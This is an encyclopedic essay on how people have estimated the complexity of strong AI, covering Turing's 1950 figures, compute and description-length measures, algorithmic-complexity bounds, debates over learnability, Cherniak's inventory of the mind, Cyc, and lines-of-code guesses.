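# Estimating how complex strong AI will be before it is built

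## What is being estimated, and in what units

Strong AI is a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Since the first electronic computers, mathematicians, engineers and forecasters have tried to estimate how hard such a system would be to build, mostly by comparing it with things they could already measure: large computer programs, the human genome, the brain, evolution and big past research projects. Their estimates are in bits, arithmetic operations or years of work. An estimate in one of these units does not determine the others, though people have sometimes argued as if it did.

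One of the earliest estimates is still a good example because it involves all of these units in a single paragraph. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

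### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of binary digits, or bits, needed to specify its state. His example of a wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer, which he was programming at the time, had about 165,000 bits. His figure for the imitation game was a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, about six thousand times the Manchester computer's capacity. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with foreseeing a gigabyte, which is eight times too much because Turing was counting bits and a byte is eight bits.

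Turing had very little evidence for the figure. Estimates of the brain's storage then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. He concluded that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10^9 bits. Nobody had measured the fraction used for higher thinking, and he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

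He then turned the length into labour. At his own rate of working he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing's calculation works only if the digits of program are binary and the sixty workers write them every day of the year. At 250 working days a year, they would finish about three quarters of the job. Turing also counts every digit of storage as one that somebody must write, although a real machine would need part of its storage for working notes. And the calculation holds, as he said, only "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Muggleton remarks that anyone who had worked on the early computers knew how much work was thrown away.

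*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from the game played with five-minute conversations. Interrogators correctly picked out the human 27% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 44% of the time against Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, well below Turing's limit. Both models were told to adopt a humanlike persona, and according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they performed much worse without that instruction. The Meta model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training. At the usual sixteen bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 6,500 times what Turing allowed.

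This shows that a system of that size is enough for the game, but it does not refute his figure, because the system's builders were not looking for the smallest one that would do. Most of what the system holds never comes up in five minutes of chat. The game is also not a test of strong AI, which would have to do the work of engineers and lawyers rather than briefly pass for one.

### The child machine

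Turing wanted a "more expeditious method" than hiring the sixty programmers. He described an adult mind as the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and suggested programming only the initial state and teaching the machine the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. Two years earlier, *Intelligent machinery* (Turing, 1948) had suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine" which education then organises.

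The proposal divides the quantity he had just estimated into *design* and *learned content*. Design is what people write, or evolution supplies, before learning begins. In a present-day AI system, it includes the code, the architecture (the pattern in which the system's parts connect) and the learning rules. Learned content is what the system takes in from data or experience and stores in its parameters, as a brain stores it in its synapses. Turing's 10^9 covers both. His sixty workers would have had to write all of it, whereas the builders of a child machine write only the design. An estimate of strong AI's complexity is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts design, learned content or both.

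The border between them is partly a matter of choice. Turing wrote that one could make the child machine as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference and fill its store with definitions and propositions from the start. Muggleton reads him as recommending the second option over both hand programming and learning from a blank sheet. Turing himself was less firm, writing that "Opinions may vary", but he did see a difficulty with the blank sheet. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate with the pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given.

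Suppose the learned content is 10^9 bits and each reward or punishment carries one bit. Twenty years of sixteen-hour days contain about 4.2 × 10^8 seconds, so the teacher would have to reward or punish the child more than twice in every waking second. Turing proposed adding other channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language. In general, builders have to write little to produce learned content, but getting it into the machine takes data and computation.

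Finding the design also takes work, even if the design is short. Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. He pictured an experimenter who teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then alters it and tries again. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped the experimenter would be quicker than evolution, though he did not say by how much, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

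### Length, computation and labour

Turing's few pages thus contain the three quantities that later estimators have studied separately. The first is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a system down completely in an agreed language or for an agreed machine. The second is computation, the number of steps a machine must carry out. The third is human effort, measured in working years or calendar time. Turing thought computation was the least of the difficulties. Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he judged that machines probably needed no more speed. Many later forecasters have disagreed and based their estimates mainly on computation.

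Turing converted program length into labour using his own rate of a thousand digits a day. That rate makes sense for someone who already knows what to write. At that pace, one person could write out a million-bit design for a child machine in under three years. But a program that short may still be very hard to find, because nearly all of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length are useless, and the daily rate doesn't account for the time needed to find a good one.

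The length of a system's description is no guide to how much computation it needs, either. Copeland, in an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes a 1952 exchange in which the mathematician Max Newman observed that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that plays perfect chess by working through every possible variation, "if you didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years" to run. Turing answered that this time factor was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty. Copeland also discusses the reverse case, which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised in 1956. A machine with a table of suitable replies to every conversation that could occur within the time allowed for the imitation game would do almost no computing, since it need only look up its next line, but the table would be astronomically long. Description length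 can therefore be traded against computation while the behaviour stays the same. Practical systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and where they lie depends on how clever their designers are.

Computation is measured in two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Running a finished system at a useful speed requires a certain rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Producing the system requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP and usually called *training compute*.

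Training a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to process one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s, if fully used, would process one image in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in 28 hours. A figure for the brain's processing rate, such as the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, is therefore an estimate of the computation needed to run a mind, and we can't infer from it how much would be needed to make one.

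Training does allow computation to replace some labour. Carlsmith describes it as turning computation, data and other resources into software that its builders would not otherwise know how to make. An estimate of training compute would therefore capture part of the difficulty of writing the software, but only if somebody could say which kinds of training produce which abilities. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the computation needed to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here much the same thing as strong AI) depends on how much its builders understand about cognition, and that almost nothing is known about the form of that dependence. On this view, there is a different number to estimate for each state of knowledge.

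### Bounds and guesses

An *upper bound* is a figure that is certainly enough for strong AI, though less may be enough. A *lower bound* is a figure below which strong AI is impossible. A *best guess* is the figure the estimator thinks most likely, and it may be too high or too low. Turing's 10^9 was a best guess, though he had some confidence that the true figure was not higher.

Many best guesses use a *reference class*, a set of past or existing cases that the estimator treats as similar enough to the new one to predict it. Turing's reference class for programming speed was only his own experience writing small programs for an early computer. Other guesses use an *anchor*, a measured quantity that stands in for what strong AI will need. Turing used the brain's storage capacity this way.

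The brain is the favourite anchor because it is a working example of the abilities in question. Carlsmith uses a bridge to illustrate what such an example can establish. Suppose you want to bridge a river, and the only such bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You then know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a better engineer would need. In the same way, the amount of computation a brain uses is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which Carlsmith stresses "may be very hard to create". But if an estimate of that amount leaves out some chemical process that matters to thinking, the figure could be too low to be an upper bound on the computation needed.

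A lower bound is much harder to establish, since it has to hold for every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. Turing's remark about rewards and punishments gives a real but narrow one, because even an ingenious pupil can't receive more information through a channel than it carries. Counting neurons doesn't give a lower bound. Yudkowsky is confident that people who knew what they were doing could build a mind as capable as a human one using fewer operations per second than the brain uses. His best argument starts from the usual rule of thumb in neuroscience that the brain performs at most about a hundred successive steps in a moment of perception, so it has to make up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, while the reverse is not generally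 true. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, which is weaker evidence because wasting energy is not the same as wasting operations.

Some tasks may be an exception. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some tasks at close to maximum efficiency and with most of its resources. For those tasks, figures about the brain would be evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

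Writers on the subject do not always use "lower bound" and "upper bound" in the strict sense. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, calls the computation a human brain does in one lifetime a "lower bound" and the computation done by evolution an "upper bound". The lifetime figure is only a low guess, since nothing rules out a system that learns from less computation than a child does. It can look like a lower bound because a newborn starts with a design that evolution has already produced, while engineers have to find their own.

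### Dates, suddenness and the number of builders

People most often make these estimates to predict when strong AI will arrive. Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when to expect advanced AI so it could direct its spending on the risks. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by less than seven years, so even crude estimates seem useful. But an early forecast of this kind was wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2010, and he expected strong AI at around the same time. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that level in 2008. Strong AI did not arrive then, because nobody knew what to run on them.

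Estimates of design complexity are more relevant to how suddenly strong AI might arrive. If the design is short, a few insights might complete it, and a project could go from a weak system to a strong one quickly. If the design has many separate parts that people must build by hand, progress should be gradual and produce many useful partial systems along the way. This inference isn't safe, because a short design may still improve slowly if each version needs more computation than anyone yet has, and a system that needs a lot of learned content may acquire it quickly if it can read a library in a day.

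The same quantities affect how many groups could build such a system. Sixty programmers working for fifty years is 3,000 years of work, which a government or a large company could pay for. A short design that somebody has already found costs almost nothing to copy, so secrecy is the main obstacle for other groups. If most of the cost is training compute, only groups that can afford the machines can build a strong system. But if the ratio of training compute to running compute is similar to ResNet-152's, far more groups could run a copy.

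## What mathematics can prove about the size of an unwritten program

Turing guessed that a billion bits would be enough for the imitation game. Mathematicians have since defined the minimum number of bits precisely, and have proved that no general method can find it.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, which look patternless but come from a short formula. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length and fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter than itself.

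Many different programs might achieve strong AI, so the relevant figure is the length of the shortest one. Programmers don't need to find that program, and they usually stop once theirs works. Even an exact minimum would therefore be only a lower bound on the length of the program people will write.

The length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, a result called the *invariance theorem*. This is because a program in language A can begin with an interpreter for language B, so the shortest program in A is at most as long as the shortest program in B plus the interpreter. Theorists mostly study strings that grow without limit, for which the constant stops mattering, but it can dominate an estimate of a single program. The usual interpreter for the language Python takes up several megabytes, or tens of millions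 of bits, so the length of a short Python script leaves out most of what a bare machine needs to run it. The theorem would hold even for a language in which a single symbol means "run this strong AI", but the constant would be as large as the AI. The length of a genome similarly leaves out the living cell needed to read it.

### Why good lower bounds are out of reach

The length in bits of any program that prints a given string is an upper bound on the string's complexity. Finding a shorter program lowers the bound. Running every shorter candidate would not prove that none of them prints the string, because some would never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

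Other general methods fail too, for a reason related to the Berry paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, so it seems to give a definition of under sixty letters for a number that should have none.

1. Suppose someone has a program, the certifier, that searches for proofs that particular strings have high complexity and never certifies a falsehood. Say it is 10,000 bits long.
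2. Write a second program that runs the certifier until it certifies some string as having a complexity above one million, then prints that string and stops.
3. The second program contains the certifier, the number one million, which takes about 30 bits to write, and a few instructions. Allow 11,000 bits for everything.
4. If the certifier ever produced such a certificate, a program of 11,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. The certificate would be false, which contradicts the first step.

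So this certifier can never certify a complexity above about 11,000 bits, although nearly all long strings exceed that. A better certifier raises the limit only by about as many bits as it adds to its own length. The argument also applies to human mathematicians, because a certifier can work through everything that follows from their axioms.

If someone built a strong AI, the length of its program would be an upper bound on the length needed, but there is no general way to prove that strong AI needs at least, say, ten million bits. Weaker evidence is still possible. Someone who makes a string by tossing coins can be almost sure that its complexity is high, and people might be able to rule out some very short programs one at a time.

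### Short descriptions of useless machines

A low figure can also mislead, as it does for Newman's perfect chess routine. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a more extreme case. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* starts from the probability that a universal machine prints a given string when coin tosses supply its program. A particular program of L bits has probability 2^−L, so short programs count the most. AIXI applies this weighting to every program that could be generating its surroundings and fits what it has observed so far, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out, because that would require knowing what every possible program will eventually print. Since the definition isn't a program, its length is not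 an upper bound on the length of strong AI.

A short description of a program can be computable but useless in practice, because computing the program from it would take too long. Suppose someone could write an automatic test for strong AI, with a time limit, in a million bits. A search program could then test all possible programs in order of length and print the first one that passes. The search program would be barely longer than the test, however long the AI was. But if the shortest AI that passes is ten million bits long, the search would have to try about 2^10,000,000 candidates.

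The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time as well as length:

Levin complexity = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

The logarithm suits a blind search because one extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the work of trying each one, so each change adds one to the total. In the example above, the search's total now includes a million bits for the test and at least ten million for the time. Writing the AI out directly gives a smaller total, so the trick no longer works.

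For any computation that people could carry out, Levin's correction is tiny. A training run of 10^26 operations adds 86 bits. A machine that had done 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would add about 118. Even going through the 10^120 chess games that Claude Shannon estimated to be possible adds only about 400, so perfect chess still counts as simple. Adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm would give it more weight, but then somebody has to decide how many steps equal one bit. It also matters whether one counts the running time of the AI or of the program that produces it. That program may run for months, while the AI has to answer in a reasonable time. Without a limit on the AI's speed, a builder could move the whole search into the AI's first step and still count the AI as a short program.

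### Predictors that have to be long

The Berry argument concerns individual strings, but lower bounds on whole tasks can sometimes be proved. Shane Legg proved one in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and guesses the next bit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least n, give or take a constant, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

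This is because any predictor can be built into a program that outputs the opposite of the predictor's guess for each bit, then shows it that bit before the next guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to flip each guess. So a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000, and no predictor of that size can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million. The bound is nearly exact, since Legg also described predictors of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. But he showed, with an argument much like the one about the certifier, that once n is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. He thought an n of around 1,000 would be large enough.

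The theorem has little bearing on real systems, because the sequences that only a long predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to generate when n is large. That includes any long sequence a practical machine could produce. But the short predictor is far too slow to use. After seeing 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. At 10^18 steps a second, its next prediction would take 2 × 10^35 years.

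So neither Legg's result nor his short predictor shows how long a useful predictor has to be. He concluded that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. An opponent with a copy of a real predictor can use the flipping trick to defeat it, with hardly more computation than it takes to run the predictor.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim about real AI. It argues that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, and therefore that no increase in computing power within reach will produce strong AI this way. This claim is about the computation needed to find a program, whereas Legg's theorem is about the program's length.

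They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The engineer can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. The formal problem is this:

*Given* a number K and a way of sampling from D, *find* a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

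Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of choosing at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n, so the engineer needs only a small chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

According to van Rooij and colleagues, no method solves this problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Their proof relies on a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Suppose you can sample strings labelled yes or no, and you know that either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts the labels perfectly or no program that short does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless a widely believed conjecture is false. But a fast method for Dr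 Ingenia's problem could tell them apart, because you could run it on some samples and test whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh ones. So no such method can exist unless the conjecture is false.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are at best "decoys".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the distributions in Hirahara's result. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would be the same if ImageNet's labelled photographs replaced human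 behaviour. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs, or even to tell bright images from dark ones, is intractable, though neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs since 2012.

The restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently doesn't help much. As Guerzhoy notes, it still allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input irreversibly. He also sees problems with repairing the proof by appealing to the complicated procedures that people can carry out with pen and paper, perhaps including some that no machine could learn from examples. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy, and if they don't, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a key that the learner never sees. The repair would also require showing that the unlearnable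 part of human behaviour is of interest in itself.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claimed proof, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The low standard of success also makes the conclusion harder to believe. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that present systems fail to meet even that standard, but a language model's replies are far more likely than random strings of letters to be something a person might write, and the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment often took them for a person's. If the theorem is only about what happens as n grows, good performance on situations of any fixed size doesn't contradict it, but the theorem also doesn't rule out good performance on situations of the size people deal with.

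People often succeed in practice on problems that are hard in theory. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

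Mathematicians can do better when the program's required output is specified exactly. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach when n is very large. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices showed that ω is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists the later improvements, which slowly lowered this bound to 2.371177.

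Lower bounds hardly improved. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the best were results such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², which improves the constant but leaves the exponent at 2. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence in this, which he did not share.

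The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. AI-generated proofs from OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4 in early October. OpenAI's proof didn't construct the algorithm, but *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Pass and Shpilka, 2026) soon supplied explicit ones. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. The proof is by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to compress certain networks, which check whether the words in a list are all different, below a size that a separate proof shows is necessary. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean. The lower bound surprised Aaronson more than the value did, because he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in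 the field.

For 57 years, researchers had correct upper and lower bounds on the exponent, but their popular guess of 2 was further from the truth than the best algorithm they already had. Even with the exact exponent known, the number of operations an actual matrix multiplication needs is quite uncertain. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method uses 10^12 multiplications. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or 5 × 10^8, which is 2,000 times fewer. No practical method comes close to that minimum, and Pass describes the hidden constants in his own algorithm as "enormous".

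The Berry argument does not rule out this lower bound, because the proof counts arithmetic operations in a restricted kind of program and does not bound the length of an arbitrary one. The proof also starts from an exact definition of the task, since a few lines of algebra define the product of two matrices. Nobody has a comparable definition of what strong AI would have to do.

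## Estimates from counting knowledge and lines of code

Nobody can define strong AI exactly enough to prove much about how long the program must be, so people have estimated its length instead. Some have listed what an adult knows and treated each item as a piece of a program. Others have judged from experience how many lines of code it would need. The estimates range from tens of thousands of lines to a billion, mostly because the high ones include learned content as well as design.

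### Three million items

The most detailed count comes from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who estimated in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that the mind contains about 10 million items, and put a question mark beside the figure. He started from the hypothesis, common in cognitive science at the time, that much of the mind is a system of rules and representations that a program could capture. He compared the length of such a program with other "big texts" in a table. A microcomputer's operating system had about 5,000 lines of code, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* had 500,000 entries. The software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, came to as much as 10 million lines. The Library of Congress held 80 million volumes, and human DNA contains 3 billion base units.

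His inventory of the mind came out somewhat lower:

| Part of the mind | Items | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 | Two dictionaries of 50,000 entries, one for speech and one for thought |
| Facts and common sense | 100,000 | As many entries as the two dictionaries |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 | One for every ten waking minutes of a 70-year life |
| Goals | 100,000 | Same as facts |
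| Visual patterns | 200,000 | A chess player who reads Chinese, knows faces and can get around town |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 | Same as vision |
| Motor skills | 200,000 | Same as vision |

The first four rows add up to 2.3 million and the last three to 600,000, so he rounded the total to 3 million.

Memories of events make up more than two thirds of the total, but the estimate of their number has little support. Cherniak assumed that a person learns something new every waking minute and forgets nine tenths of it. If people keep only one such memory in a hundred, the whole inventory shrinks to just over a million items, and if they keep everything, it grows to about 25 million. He called his figures "crude numerological estimates" that might be off by a couple of orders of magnitude. For the rest of his argument he used a range of 1 to 10 million items, usually 10 million.

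He then checked whether the brain has room for 10 million items. He assumed that the cerebral cortex has 10 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses (connections) each, or 5 × 10^13 synapses in total, and that a fifth of these store items. That leaves a million synapses per item. At one bit per synapse, each item could fill about 60 typed pages.

This test was easy to pass. By Cherniak's standard, the estimate would have failed only if there were fewer than 24 synapses per item, because giving each of 10 million items its own label takes 24 bits. By the same reasoning, the cortex has room for about 260 billion items with 38-bit labels. The test still rules out a mind that holds the full text of the Library of Congress, which would need about 40 times as many bits as the available synapses provide.

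### Why nobody could debug it

To compare the mind with missile-defence software, Cherniak also needed a length for each item. He assumed 100 statements of code per item, so 10 million items make a billion statements, 100 times the 10 million lines planned for missile defence. He had no measurement of this length either, though he thought anything under one typed page would be absurdly small. Yet one of his footnotes reports that medical AI researchers had estimated that internal medicine would take a million facts, each only ten words of code long. At that length, about a line per item, his 3 million items would make a shorter program than the missile-defence software.

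In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence, arguing that missile defence software could never be trustworthy. Cherniak thought the mind's program would be even less trustworthy. Studies had found about one bug for every 100 statements even in properly tested software. At that rate, a program of a billion statements would have ten million bugs, and corrections tend to introduce more bugs than the original code had.

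Besides its size, a program for the mind would be hard to test because a person's beliefs affect one another. A fault in one can spread to others, and testing the parts separately will not catch it. Testing every combination is infeasible. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it could not have finished checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency. Mathematical proofs of correctness would not solve the problem either. Programmers had managed them only for programs of a few hundred lines, and Cherniak expected the mind to be a patchwork of special-purpose rules without the regular structure that makes such proofs easier.

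His best argument is that bugs would be hard to define. People reason by shortcuts that are fast and sometimes wrong, so a faithful model of a person must sometimes be wrong too. A tester would need to say which mistakes are acceptable in which situations, and that depends on human purposes nobody has written down.

Cherniak concluded that people could not verify that a program for the human mind was correct and complete, even if it was. He did not claim that such a program could not exist or run, and he left open that a simpler program with a very different design might show the full range of human-level intelligent behaviour. His figure of a billion statements is therefore a guess about one design, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound for strong AI.

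Cherniak's estimates are also a poor guide to how much work it would take to build a mind, unless programmers have to write all the items themselves. People learn nearly everything in the inventory. Cherniak cites a finding that the average eight-year-old recognises over 14,000 root words, or about five new words a day from the age of eighteen months. The two million memories are of one person's life, and a strong AI could do without them. He mentions special-purpose modules for grammar and early vision but never counts them, although they are the part of the mind most likely to need designing.

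### Cyc

Cherniak reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar estimate in 1968, when he said that a million "elements of knowledge" would be enough for a machine of very great intelligence. In 1991 the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum collected several more estimates near a million. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Another, from Minsky, multiplied 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour, although 21 years contain only 184,000 hours, including sleep. A third assigned one of a trillion brain cells to each pair of concepts, which gives a million concepts because a trillion is a million squared. The agreement is weak evidence, since each calculation includes a number that somebody chose, and words, facts and concepts are different units.

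In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that programs built on specialists' rules broke down whenever they met something their builders had not foreseen, and that programs designed to learn got stuck because they lacked a large stock of knowledge to learn from. People usually learn something new by finding the nearest thing they already know and noting the exceptions. Cyc's staff would do the same by copying an existing entry and editing it, so adding entries should get easier as the collection grew.

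According to Cherniak, Lenat expected to need about 300 programmer-years and a decade to enter the knowledge in a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the whole job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years.

The team realised that it mainly needed the facts encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found such facts. They would take a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" and notice that a reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. They would generalise this to animals, then add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for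 life and doesn't share it with another horse. Good generalisations saved much work. One rule, that two kinds of living thing don't overlap unless one is a subtype of the other, replaced about a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

A later article, also called *CYC*, reported that by 1995 the project had taken 100 person-years and produced about a million hand-written axioms. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. If the final number was 30 million, each person averaged 10,000 a year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. Lenat had hoped for a much larger speedup. Around 1990 he expected Cyc to know enough by 1995 to learn the rest by reading, but it never did. Hiring more people was no solution, because in the company's experiments larger teams usually got less done in total.

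The knowledge was also of little use without efficient ways to reason with it. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle draw conclusions from any of its assertions, but it was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. It had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The estimates of a million elements made no separate allowance for them.

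Cyc works. It can often produce a hundred-step argument in seconds, and it can answer questions such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on commercial uses such as selecting patients for medical studies and spotting insider trading. But other researchers made little use of it, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because it was a closed system. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

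Because Cyc did not become a strong AI, its size is not an upper bound. Its failure also doesn't prove that Minsky's million was too low, since a different million elements, used better, might be enough. But it is strong evidence against writing the knowledge by hand. Language models have since acquired a great deal of common sense by training on text that seldom states it outright. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus did not think this common sense was reliable enough, and they proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc. They reported that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. Current models are unlikely to make that mistake, even though nobody wrote a rule for them stating that people who kill themselves die.

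### Tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, gave a far lower estimate in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Carmack*. He thought AGI, by which he meant a system able to do any job that people do through a computer, would likely take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". He said one person could conceivably write that much code, but not a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were still missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

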